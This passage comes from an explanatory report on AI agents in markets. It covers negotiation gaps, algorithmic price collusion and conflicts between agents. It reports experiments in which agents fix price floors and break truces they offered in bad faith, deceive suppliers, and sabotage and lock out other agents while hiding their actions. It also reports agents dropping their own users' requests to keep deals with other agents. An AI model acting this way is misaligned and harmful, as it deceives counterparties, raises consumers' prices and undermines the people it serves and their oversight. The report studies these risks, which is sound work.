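| Trained without rivals | 62% | 16% | $90 | $41 |
| Trained against rivals | 92% | 92% | $29 | $36 |
| Calculates the best price to offer | 79% | 76% | $80 | $75 |
| Follows simple rules | 93% | 94% | −$46 | −$62 |

A trucking company that judged only by the number of jobs won would choose the simple rules, which won nearly every job at a price below the usual one. The program trained without rivals did better than the simple rules even in the market with seven shippers, winning few jobs but making about $255 on each. The scoring overstates its performance, though, because it leaves out what an idle truck costs its owner.

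Practice against rivals did not produce a good agent either. That program negotiated several deals at once in the tournament, but the input describing its other negotiations had never varied during training, so it had not learned to take those negotiations into account. When it played a shipper, its opening offer was close to the highest price it was allowed to pay, and the carriers accepted immediately. The steady 92 per cent is also weak evidence that the training helped, since the simple rules won as many jobs without training.

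No program did best in every market. With nine shippers and seven carriers, the carrier program trained without rivals earned $142 per negotiation, more than any other carrier. Similarly, an agent could get a nurse an excellent salary when hospitals are short of staff, but price her out of every job when fifty people apply. Among the shippers' programs in the market with nine shippers and seven carriers, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues found no reliable difference in profit between any two. How much an agent's quality matters evidently depends on which side of the market a person is on.

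De Avila-Armenta and colleagues also tested nine openly available language models, each in a smaller market where it competed with the same three specialized negotiating programs. Against the two strongest programs, the models did reliably worse in 32 of 36 comparisons and better in none. An 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama won a job every time but charged on average $113 less than the usual price. Its client would have taken a loss that was hard to spot because the trucks were full.

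The ranking depended on more than model size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama made the highest average profit of any shipper in its group, although the lead could be due to chance. A DeepSeek model of the same size found a match in only 2.5 per cent of negotiations, because the computer was too slow to run it within the 90-second limit. So two people with equally good models could get very different results if one can pay for faster hardware.

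The market was artificial, the programs bargained only over price, no people took part, and none of the leading commercial models competed. The researchers are all affiliated with the AI lab of Freight Technologies, a company in the business they simulated. The tournament is best read as a warning about tests in which an agent faces one opponent at a time, which may be the only tests its maker has run.

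### What would narrow the agent quality gap

There is now good evidence that people represented by stronger models get better deals in small trades between colleagues. The models were assigned at random, and the stronger one did better both as buyer and as seller. Its advantage was about an eighth, and it is not known whether that would carry over to a larger purchase, such as a $20,000 car. Anthropic has since released stronger models, so the gap between the best agent and an affordable one may have changed.

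Giving everyone the same model is the most direct remedy for unequal agents. A marketplace could do this by supplying the agents for both buyers and sellers. But one person's agent may still have more information about its user or more computing time. The marketplace could also steer both agents towards its own interests, and identical agents may all try to get the same thing at once. If users can bring their own agents, equality is hard to maintain because anyone who upgrades first gets better prices until the others do too.

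Disclosure would cost much less. A label naming the model would mean little to most people, since the participants struggled to see the difference in their own results. A message that similar bicycles sold for $65 this month would be more useful to someone whose agent has just accepted $38, and a marketplace has the data to send it. Independent testers could also have agents represent fictional buyers and sellers with known reservation prices, and publish the share of the surplus each agent secures. A single score would be hard to defend after the freight tournament, so the testers would need to include crowded markets as well as empty ones.

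If Anna's agent learned that Ben's runs on a weak model, it could hold out for a higher price, so disclosure meant to protect Ben would hurt him. The label should therefore go to the user and stay hidden from the other side. Even then, an experienced agent might recognise a weak opponent from the way it bargains.

A government or consumer association could also offer a good agent free of charge, much as legal aid provides a lawyer. Everyone would then have access to a good agent, and anyone could still pay for a better one. The free agent would have to improve as quickly as the paid ones, and the office running it would have to keep each client's secrets from the other whenever it represented both parties to a deal. Who should pay when such an agent makes a bad bargain is a separate legal question.

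Markets can also make bargaining skill matter less. Shops with fixed prices already do this, and an arbiter with a fixed formula would partly do it, though some agents could still be better than others at choosing which limit to report. None of these measures helps when an agent has misunderstood its user. In that case, ten more minutes of conversation with the user may help more than a better model would.

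### What no field study has measured

In these experiments, agents traded household goods, books, chips and imaginary freight. Nobody risked much of their own money, and nobody faced a company, the opponent most consumers will meet. A retailer's agent may hold thousands of negotiations a day and learn from each, while its customer buys one sofa in ten years. Anthropic expects companies in such markets to have very different incentives from volunteers with $100 each, including an incentive to design offers that catch an agent's attention whether or not they suit its user.

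Anthropic assigned models at random, so rich and poor participants had the same chance of getting the better one. Random assignment makes the experiments convincing, but they can't show whether wealthier people would get better agents, which matters most for inequality. In a real market, people choose and pay for their agents. If wealthier people buy stronger ones, the difference in agents adds to existing inequality. But agents might reduce inequality if cheap ones are good enough for most purposes, because many people who now bargain alone would be represented for the first time. No study described here recorded who uses which agent and what they earn.

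No one followed users long enough to see whether they switch providers. The argument about competition between providers depends on users switching, which a week of trading is too short to test.

A large marketplace could answer several of these questions within a year. It could first ask a sample of customers what they would pay or accept, then give half of them a free upgrade to a stronger agent and compare the two groups' prices, completed deals, complaints and departures. No customer in the sample would get a worse agent than they already had, but people dealing with the upgraded customers might get worse prices, so the marketplace would have to measure their results too.

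## Whether competing agents collude, or break their agreements

Two agents that agree to stop fighting over a shared computer may harm nobody, but when two shops' agents agree to stop undercutting each other, the shops' customers pay higher prices.

### Two shops and a kettle

Suppose two shops sell the same kettle, which costs them $10 at wholesale. Every week 100 customers would pay up to $20 for one, and another 30 would pay up to $15. Everyone buys from the cheaper shop, or half go to each if the prices are equal.

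If both shops charge $20, each sells 50 kettles and earns $500 a week. But if one shop cuts its price to $19.99, it sells 100 and earns $999. Its rival then does better by charging $19.98, and the undercutting continues until the price is close to $10 and neither shop earns much. Economists call this Bertrand competition, after the nineteenth-century mathematician Joseph Bertrand.

An agreement to stay at $20 brings the two shops $1,000 a week, which comes from the 100 customers who still buy and pay $10 more each. The other 30 customers lose $150 in total, which nobody gains, because they go without a kettle that was worth $5 more to each of them than the competitive price.

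Each shop would profit at first from breaking such an agreement, but repeated dealings can make keeping it more profitable. Suppose each shop will drop to $10 for good once the other undercuts it, and each week there is a 75 per cent chance that the two will still be competing the week after. Staying at $20 then brings a shop $500 / (1 − 0.75) = $2,000 on average. Undercutting brings $999 once and almost nothing afterwards. The shops can keep prices at $20 this way without talking, as long as each expects the other to retaliate.

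More sellers make the high price harder to keep. Five shops would each earn only $200 a week, or an average total of $800 over time, so a shop would earn more by undercutting the others for $999. In general, n shops can hold the price if the chance of another week is at least about 1 − 1/n, which is 50 per cent for two shops, 80 per cent for five and 88 per cent for eight.

Slow detection also encourages cheating. A shop in the two-shop market could expect about $2,310 from undercutting its rival if the rival took three weeks to notice. Software that checks rivals' prices every few minutes removes most of that gain, so agents could make high prices easier to sustain even if nobody designed them to.

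### From learning programs to language models

Researchers first saw this behavior in much simpler programs. In 2020, Calvano, Calzolari and two colleagues studied sellers that used Q-learning, a method in which a program tries out prices and gradually comes to favor those that earn the most in the long run. The programs could not communicate, yet they settled on prices above the competitive level. They also learned to punish a seller that undercut the others, and then to return to the high price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) later tested such programs and found that when one seller cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, which made undercutting unprofitable.

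Q-learning programs need a long and costly training period, and competitors can easily exploit them. Language models need no such training, so Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested whether they would also keep prices high. Two models set prices in a repeated market where the products differed slightly, so the cheaper seller did not win every customer. Each was told to maximize its firm's long-run profit and could see past prices. Neither knew how demand worked, and they could not message each other. They quickly reached prices above the competitive level.

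Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions had a large effect on the sellers' profits. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, while another mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. Both led to high prices, but the first brought the sellers close to the profit a monopolist would have made. Neither set suggested collusion, so a regulator who read them might find nothing wrong.

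Fish and colleagues also tested why the models avoided price cuts. They rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with passages from other sessions that warned against price wars. Prices then rose substantially. In the August 2026 version of their paper, they report that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4, which they first tested.

### Price floors by the third round

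Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2026, with three to eight agents in each pricing game. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent argued that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which customers. By the third round, the agents had agreed on explicit price floors.

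When Anthropic then removed every direct means of communication between the agents, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. A marketplace could close private channels, but it would have to keep prices public so that customers could compare shops.

Anthropic's agents failed to cooperate in another game, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which they could talk to one another. They all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time, which sharply reduced their earnings. Anthropic attributes both results to the agents' similarity. Near-identical agents that all consider a high price sensible will keep charging it, but if they all decide to cheat in the same round, no cooperating agent is left to exploit.

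Anthropic does not name the models or give the number of runs for either game, so the results show that agents can collude or betray one another, but not how often they would.

### A vending contest with broken truces

Andon Labs, a start-up in San Francisco, tests AI models by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models operate competing vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, and can email, trade with and pay one another. The round of 24 July 2026 included Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, the agents knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models, because each used a human name.

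Dagens reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15 a drink and immediately undercut them at $2.14. Opus first lowered its own prices to match, then began offering truces that, according to its reasoning logs, it intended to break at once to drain its rivals' cash. Over the year, Opus broke 11 price agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. The rivals kept writing to the simulated management to demand fines or disqualification, but it never intervened.

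Opus gained less from these tactics than some reports suggest. Dagens says it finished the contest with a record balance of $11,182, but Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* lists that figure as its average over five runs without competitors. TechFeed reports final contest balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus and $3,200 for Kimi. Opus broke the most agreements and came a close second, but one round is not enough to tell whether it would have earned more by keeping them.

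Other models behaved differently in Andon's tests. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 took part in price cartels, though less than earlier models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations. GPT-5.5 won its round by charging less, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*.

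Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that the three models did not collude with one another in September, but that all three deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 misrepresented terms it had already agreed with suppliers, and GPT-6 Sol, which won three of the four contests, kept goods it had not paid for.

### What holds a high price together

The agents in the vending contest had several reasons to cheat. The only penalty for breaking a promise was retaliation, and each agent could expect that to stop when the year ended, as in the simulated war games with a known last round.

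The vending agents also had instructions to outperform their rivals, which makes retaliation less effective. If one kettle shop undercuts the other, it moves $999 ahead in the first week. The price war that follows costs each shop $500 a week compared with keeping the agreement, so the cheater stays $999 ahead. The threat of a price war can therefore deter an agent that is trying to make money, but not one that is only trying to beat its rival.

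In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied such conditions one at a time. Their sellers ran on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available model, and were instructed to maximize profit over either a long period ("patient" in the table) or a short one ("short-sighted").

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | 22% |
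| One patient and one short-sighted seller | 10% |
| Two short-sighted sellers | About 0% |
| Two sellers, one with less access to past prices | 7% |
| Three patient sellers | 36% |
| Four patient sellers | 11% |
| Five patient sellers | 3% |

Most of these results fit the kettle example. A short-sighted seller gives little weight to next month's price war, and one that cannot see its rival's past prices cannot reliably detect a cut, so it cannot credibly threaten to punish one. Surprisingly, three sellers raised prices further than two, although they took longer. Anthropic's agents colluded in games with up to eight sellers, while five sellers were enough to prevent collusion in this experiment. The two experiments differ in too many ways to explain the discrepancy.

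The way a company connects a model to its market also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where the cheapest seller takes every customer. Agents that chose a new price each round after reading the full history of both sellers' prices could keep prices high. When both sellers instead used agents that received only summaries of their own past profits and updated their pricing every 25 rounds, prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that inspecting the model and its instructions is not enough to predict what it will charge.

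### High prices without a cartel

The sellers in these experiments may not be colluding. In the usual economic sense, a cartel holds because its members would punish anyone who cheated. Tran and Yu point out that high prices alone do not show whether the sellers would punish cheating.

They tested this by copying a market while it was running and forcing one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single round. Random choices were the same in both versions, so any later difference came from the cut. If both sellers charge $1.81 and the forced cut takes one of them to $1.63, a rival that fully matches the cut also charges $1.63 in the next round. Even without collusion, a seller that maximises only its current profit would match 29 to 44 per cent of the cut.

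Tran and Yu tested nine language models in the pricing game without further training, and only GPT-5.2 responded like an enforcer. Several of the others seemed to base their prices on the size of the numbers. When Tran and Yu multiplied every amount of money by ten, a strategic seller should have multiplied its price by ten, but some models charged much less or much more than ten times their earlier price.

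Tran and Yu also trained a small model through repeated play. The version trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep its price high but never to punish a cut. The version trained against a rival that kept undercutting it learned to match the cuts. Both versions could earn cartel profits when playing against a copy of themselves. Only the version trained against the undercutting rival protected those profits by punishing price cuts, and only in four of nine training runs.

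These results weaken Fish and colleagues' claim that their sellers punished price cuts, which they inferred partly from how prices moved together, but not the finding that customers paid more. Keppo and colleagues argue that regulators should focus on the price rather than the thinking behind it, since they cannot read executives' minds either. But the remedy depends on the cause. Showing a seller the sales it is losing may lower its price if it has misread demand, but would not if it is colluding, because it already takes those lost sales into account.

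### Sellers that run on different models

In most of these experiments, every seller used the same model. Real competitors may buy models from different companies. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether that makes collusion harder. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds without communicating, in 20 runs for each combination of models. Each product cost 1.00 to supply. The competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximized joint profit was 2.05. The profit column shows how much of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit the sellers captured.

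| Models used by the four sellers | Average price | Extra profit captured |
|---|---|---|
| All Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| All Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| All DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| All GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Profits can be misleading. In the market with four GPT sellers, the sellers charged so much that customers stopped buying, and they earned less than they would have under competition. Similarly, every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in 4 of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. Each firm in those runs earned less than half the competitive profit, yet the agents described the situation as a stable, cooperative equilibrium.

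Mixing models did not reliably bring prices down. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured more of the extra profit than four Gemini sellers or four Claude sellers. The market with one seller of each kind came close to the competitive price, but after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures, its lower profits could plausibly have been due to chance. Lee used each company's cheapest model with as little reasoning as possible, so stronger models might behave differently.

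Keppo and colleagues found more benefit from variety. When one seller used a language model and the other used Q-learning, prices were only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level, instead of 22 per cent. But when the sellers used a large and a small version of the same language model, prices stayed 21 per cent above that level, with the larger model leading and the smaller following. Using different suppliers may therefore protect less against collusion than using different kinds of pricing software.

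In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini, the model that raised prices, gained the least of the three models that kept them profitably high. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its own only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it, so Claude and DeepSeek could charge a few cents less and take more of the customers. Prices stayed high even though some sellers constantly undercut others, which shows that collusion and betrayal can happen together.

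### Petrol stations and online shops

In the laboratory, the number of sellers is fixed, so no new seller can enter and undercut the others, and the agents have little to consider besides profit. A real company that colludes also risks a fine and damage to its reputation. These differences could make collusion rarer outside the laboratory, although companies will often want their pricing agents to maximize profit too.

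The best field evidence concerns older software. Lee summarizes a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others, which found that where two stations competed locally, profit margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This makes it less likely that margins rose simply because the software helped each station understand its customers better. Lee also cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found pricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion.

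Software can raise prices without any coordination between equals. Lee reports that Brown and MacKay found in 2023 that prices rise for all sellers when some have faster pricing technology than others. A slower seller has little reason to offer a discount, because it knows that a faster seller will match the discount almost at once.

Companies have begun to use generative AI for pricing. Keppo and colleagues cite Delta Airlines, which has announced its use for some domestic fares, and Fish and colleagues cite Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. Keppo and colleagues say these systems are too new to provide large-scale public data. Nobody yet knows whether language models raise prices in real markets as they do in experiments.

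### What competition law forbids

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that restrain trade, and people who fix prices can go to prison. Rivals that merely watch each other and charge the same high price generally do not break this law. Courts look for further evidence of an agreement, such as messages between the companies or conduct that would make no sense for a company acting alone.

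The European Union's main rule, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, also covers "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly coordinate without reaching a full agreement. But companies are allowed to adapt independently to what their rivals do.

If managers had played Anthropic's pricing game, both systems would have treated its two versions very differently. Negotiating price floors over a private channel would have been price fixing, while only matching public listings would probably have been lawful, even though customers could pay the same price in both cases.

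It is less clear what happens when agents make an explicit deal that no person intended or knew about. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors say that a pricing algorithm remains under its user's control, much like an employee, so a company cannot escape liability by blaming the software. American officials have also warned against this excuse. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department as saying in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance." His remark does not settle whether a court would treat an unintended deal between agents as an agreement between their companies.

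Competitors can also coordinate through a shared pricing tool, without contacting one another. In 2024, the Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software used competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents to them. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using rivals' current confidential data to set rents. But in *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), the Ninth Circuit held that Las Vegas hotels did not restrain trade merely by licensing the same pricing software. Two shops that separately license the same language model look more like the hotels than the landlords, unless the provider pools their data.

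States can go further than federal law. Since January 2026, California has banned companies from using or distributing a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy, and from coercing others into adopting the prices it recommends.

European companies can be liable for collusion if they stay silent. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent agencies a message announcing a limit on discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that courts could presume that agencies which knew of the message had colluded, unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting. If an AI agent read such a message but did not tell its principal, it could be hard to decide whether the principal knew of it.

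Some harm may occur without coordination between competitors. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes research by Affonso in which platforms and sellers independently learned strategies that together exploited the biases of AI shopping agents. Shoppers lost money even though there was no agreement that a regulator could prosecute.

### Instructions, audits and replacement agents

Telling agents not to collude is the simplest remedy, but it has had mixed results in experiments. Keppo and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini responded to such instructions. Lee cites a 2026 experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and others in which instructions prohibiting collusion did not reduce it, but outside enforcement did. Instructions also don't help when a company profits from its agent's collusion and leaves them out.

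Keppo and colleagues suggest limiting the data that competitors share, as the government sought to do in the RealPage case. They also suggest that merger reviewers consider whether a deal would make companies' pricing goals more alike. Limits on data are difficult to apply to public prices, which help shoppers as well as colluding sellers. Supporters of designed markets might instead have a marketplace give more prominence to sellers that cut their prices. That would increase the reward for undercutting without hiding anything from customers.

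*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) calls for certification of agents that make market decisions. It reports that even a small DeepSeek model colluded tacitly, and that adding random noise to the market did not help prevent it. Tran and Yu's forced price cuts could be part of a certification test. But if Bichler and colleagues are right, officials would have to test the agent as the company uses it, including the price history it sees, and repeat the test after important changes.

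Testing a pricing system requires access to it, and companies have reasons to keep theirs secret. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advised clients in 2023 not to publish information about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could see this as a way of communicating with competitors. The concern is reasonable, since programs that can read each other's code can cooperate more easily, as in the heirs' prisoner's dilemma. Companies could show their code to a regulator without showing it to rivals.

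Breaking up a cartel may not bring prices down either. In a small pilot, *Sticky Collusion* (2026) had pairs of agents running on GPT-6-Luna set prices for 30 rounds. Three of the five pairs colluded, and the other two charged more than a monopolist would. The experimenters then continued each colluding market for ten more rounds in several versions. Across the three markets, prices stayed in the collusive range in all 30 additional rounds when both original agents remained, in 9 of 30 when one was replaced, and in 1 of 30 when both were. But the new agents opened near the highest price the experiment allowed, so customers faced higher prices after the collusion ended.

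## Whether agents can end a conflict among themselves

A price war at least benefits customers, but when agents destroy one another's work, everyone they act for would gain if they stopped. Anthropic created such a conflict in an experiment it published in August 2026.

### Three agents and one program

Anthropic gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a program written in Python, and told one to convert it to Rust, another to Go and the third to TypeScript. Each copy worked from its own computer, the program ran on a fourth, and none of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic watched each episode for four hours and ran 120 episodes with each model it tested.

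All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They undid one another's work, shut one another out and disguised what they were doing, and their methods became more aggressive as the conflict continued. The episodes ended in four ways.

| Ending | What counted | What it meant for the three requests |
|---|---|---|
| **Force** | One agent locked the others out | The winner could carry out its own |
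| **Passivity** | All but one agent refused to continue | The remaining agent could carry out its own |
| **Truce** | All the agents agreed on a way to stop | It depended on the agreement |
| **Not settled** | The fight was still going on after four hours | None was safe from the other agents |

With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of episodes (about 118 of 120) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end at all. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models usually settled within two hours. Anthropic says the older models failed because they could not consider what the other agents were trying to do.

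The 98 per cent figure is based on how the episodes ended, and some were far from peaceful before that. In some Mythos episodes, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that a more capable model is not necessarily better at coordinating and may use force sooner.

In many of the episodes that ended in a truce, the agents apologized, removed their harmful code, explained that their instructions conflicted and asked a person to step in. They stopped fighting without human mediation but left it to a human to decide which language to use. Anthropic does not report how many truces were of this kind.

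### A contest the agents designed

In several episodes with Mythos 5, the agents settled the dispute too. They agreed to compare how well the program performed in each language, ran the tests and accepted the result. The Rust version won, and the agents working on Go and TypeScript handed over the program and gave up their own assignments.

The agents settled the conflict entirely without human mediation, since no person proposed the test, ran it or confirmed the result. A settlement based on forecasts might have rewarded the best saboteur, whereas a performance test at least measures something the program's users may care about.

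However, the agents were biased about what to measure. The one assigned to Rust reasoned that Rust would probably win a performance test, and described its proposal as "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also reminded itself not to be seen picking measures that suited it.

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose the three versions receive these scores out of ten.

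| | Rust | Go | TypeScript |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10 | 8 | 5 |
| Ease of making changes | 4 | 9 | 7 |
| Fit with the staff's skills | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| **Total** | 17 | 22 | 21 |
| **Total if skills count double** | 20 | 27 | 30 |

Rust wins on speed alone, Go wins if all three measures count equally, and TypeScript wins if the staff's skills count double, so each agent could propose a reasonable-sounding test that favored its own language. Drawing one of the three proposals at random would give each agent the same chance of winning, but the outcome would mostly be decided by chance. It would be better to use priorities that the program's owner had set before anyone knew which language those priorities favored.

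Two of the three users didn't get what they had asked for, even if the test was fair. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* points out that the losing agents dropped these users' requests to keep an agreement with the other agents. One user might have chosen Go because the company's engineers already knew it, and a speed test would have missed that reason.

### Conceding or asking a person

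Conceding was clearly better than continuing the sabotage, but asking a person would probably have been better still. The conflict came from the instructions, and only the people who gave them could say which instructions mattered most. The agents also had no evident authority to give up their assignments, much as a lawyer may advise a client to settle but doesn't normally drop the case without asking.

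As a rough rule, waiting for an answer is worthwhile when it reduces the expected loss from a wrong choice by more than the delay costs. Suppose a delay until the next morning costs each of the three users $200, or $600 in all, and fixing a conversion of the program to the wrong language would cost the company $30,000. Asking is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a wrong choice by more than two percentage points. If three colleagues' agents merely disagree over where to order lunch, a half-hour wait may be worse than settling for somebody's second choice.

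People can also be slow, biased or hard to reach, and the three users might quarrel as much as their agents did. The agents could make the decision easier by stopping work, restoring the original program and sending all three users the test results. If no user replied in time, the agents could run the winning version temporarily and keep the others.

Users could prevent much of the trouble by telling their agents in advance what to do on meeting another agent with conflicting instructions. A user might tell an agent to stop and report the conflict, or authorize it to accept the result of a test the company has chosen. An agent that conceded under that authorization would be carrying out its user's wishes.

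*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* recommends rules that agents cannot rewrite among themselves. Each agent would have only the access it needs, so that none could lock out the others, and someone outside the group would decide whether each task was complete. Such rules would have made the fight less likely. But they require someone with authority over every agent, and rival companies have no such person.

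### Recognizing that the other side has orders too

Ending a conflict takes several abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. It must first realize that its opponent is also following instructions. The migration agents all got this wrong at first, even though they ran on the same model and might have guessed how another copy would behave.

Agents can fail in this way even when nobody is hostile. Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave simulated users everyday tasks that required sharing something, such as a computing budget or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. In all four settings, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. Some agents overrode other users' requests or made unsupported claims about other people.

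When Paliskara and colleagues stopped agents from placing a food order until they had read their messages, more of the failed orders succeeded than when the researchers simply reran them. Some of these failures therefore came less from selfishness than from agents not reading their messages. Using one agent for everyone would avoid the problem among friends ordering dinner, but two companies in a dispute are unlikely to tell the same agent their secrets.

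An agent that does listen to others also has to judge whether what they say is true. In another of Anthropic's experiments, an agent chose between options such as two routes, using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. Mythos 5 made the right choice about 85 per cent of the time even when lies became frequent, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62 per cent.

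The opposite mistake, ignoring a truthful source that disagrees with everyone else, was more common. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, for example in hiring. The facts they all knew favored the worse option, and each fact that favored the better one was known to only one agent. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, compared with 17 to 36 per cent for the other models. A single agent that knew all the facts was almost always right. In a dispute over programming languages, the decisive fact might be one user's reason for wanting Go, and most of these models would probably have given it too little weight.

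### Agreeing on a contract or a mediator

Once agents understand the conflict, they need a procedure both sides will accept. Tests of whether they can find one often use games like the heirs' prisoner's dilemma, in which each heir can spend $10,000 or $30,000 on the lawsuit.

A contract can solve the dilemma much as a $10,000 deposit would, except that the penalty goes to the other heir. If an heir who overspends against a restrained opponent must pay that opponent $10,000, the overspender does worse than by showing restraint. The restrained heir gets $25,000, more than the $20,000 from overspending too, so restraint is better whatever the other heir does.

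The heirs could instead let a mediator choose for them. It would spend $10,000 for each heir if both did, and $30,000 for that heir if only one did. Handing over the decision would never leave an heir worse off than overspending.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models could use such arrangements. Six models played four games of this kind in every combination, with instructions to maximize their own points. Before a game with a contract or a mediator, each player proposed one and then all the players voted on the proposals. The table shows the players' average result under each arrangement, on a scale where 0 per cent is what they would get if nobody cooperated and 100 per cent is what they would get if everyone did.

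| Arrangement | How it works | Gain from cooperation achieved |
|---|---|---|
| None | Players meet once | 7% |
| Reputation, longer records | Partners change; players also see how their partners' earlier partners behaved | 23% |
| Reputation, shorter records | Partners change; players see only their partners' recent games | 32% |
| Repetition | The same players meet again and remember | 59% |
| Mediator | Players can hand over their decision | 70% |
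| Contract | Players pay one another depending on what they do | 80% |

The players also helped to design the most successful arrangements. In most of the games, at least one proposal won everyone's approval 70 to 90 per cent of the time. The quality of the proposals varied more. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts made cooperating at least as good for a player as not cooperating, whatever the others did. But most models proposed such contracts only 50 to 67 per cent of the time in a game where one player invests and the other decides whether to share the returns.

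Competition between models also helped, but only when the agents had contracts, mediators or repetition. Tewolde and colleagues simulated users who gradually switched to whichever model had earned the most. Cooperation rose to at least 99 per cent of the possible gain with one of these arrangements, but fell from 7 to 2 per cent without any. Nobody had to train the models to be kind, which supports the idea that selfish agents can settle conflicts if someone gives them suitable tools.

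However, the contracts did not divide the gains evenly. On the same scale, one version of Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 114 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56 per cent and the older GPT-4o averaged 45 per cent. A player can exceed 100 per cent because others may pay it more than it would earn if everyone cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues found that Claude could be too nice when contracts were available, though its average has a wide margin of error. A user whose agent is the weaker negotiator may therefore prefer a mediator with fixed rules, even if contracts create more total value.

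The games also had clear payoffs and only a few possible moves. When agents have to write rules for an open-ended task, they can spend much of their effort on procedure. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes an experiment in which political scientist Andy Hall had AI agents write a constitution to guide their policy recommendations. The constitution grew from 200 words to nearly 10,000, and the agents spent more time debating procedure than policy.

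Putting one agent in charge sometimes helps. Paliskara and colleagues found that a designated leader and clearly stated priorities improved results when agents shared a budget. But when Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one of them chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* suggests this was because the chief executive had no power to cancel work or control spending.

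Agents do not always need a formal procedure to settle a conflict. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) found that language models tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, both when sharing a network's capacity and in a market where producers decide how much to make. They note that the results depend on the model and its instructions. However, cooperation among the producers may amount to collusion.

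### Keeping to the result

The experiment enforced every contract automatically, so the success of contracts in these games is little evidence that agents keep promises. A company that relied on its rival's agent to pay voluntarily might do much worse. In Andon Labs' vending contest, for example, the agents repeatedly broke their price agreements.

Reputation, which is meant to make such promises more reliable, was the least effective arrangement that Tewolde and colleagues tested. The models usually refused to cooperate with a partner that had just failed to cooperate with someone else. But they also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record. Longer records worked even less well, perhaps because the models struggled to use the extra information. Tomašev and colleagues propose marketplaces that give agents signed records of past deals. Such marketplaces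 would also need to check that other agents reward a good record.

If an agent acts through a program that others can read, they can check beforehand whether it is likely to keep a promise. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, showed language models the code of 239 programs that play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked them to predict whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the programs' names hidden, and 84 per cent with almost every name in the code scrambled. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict.

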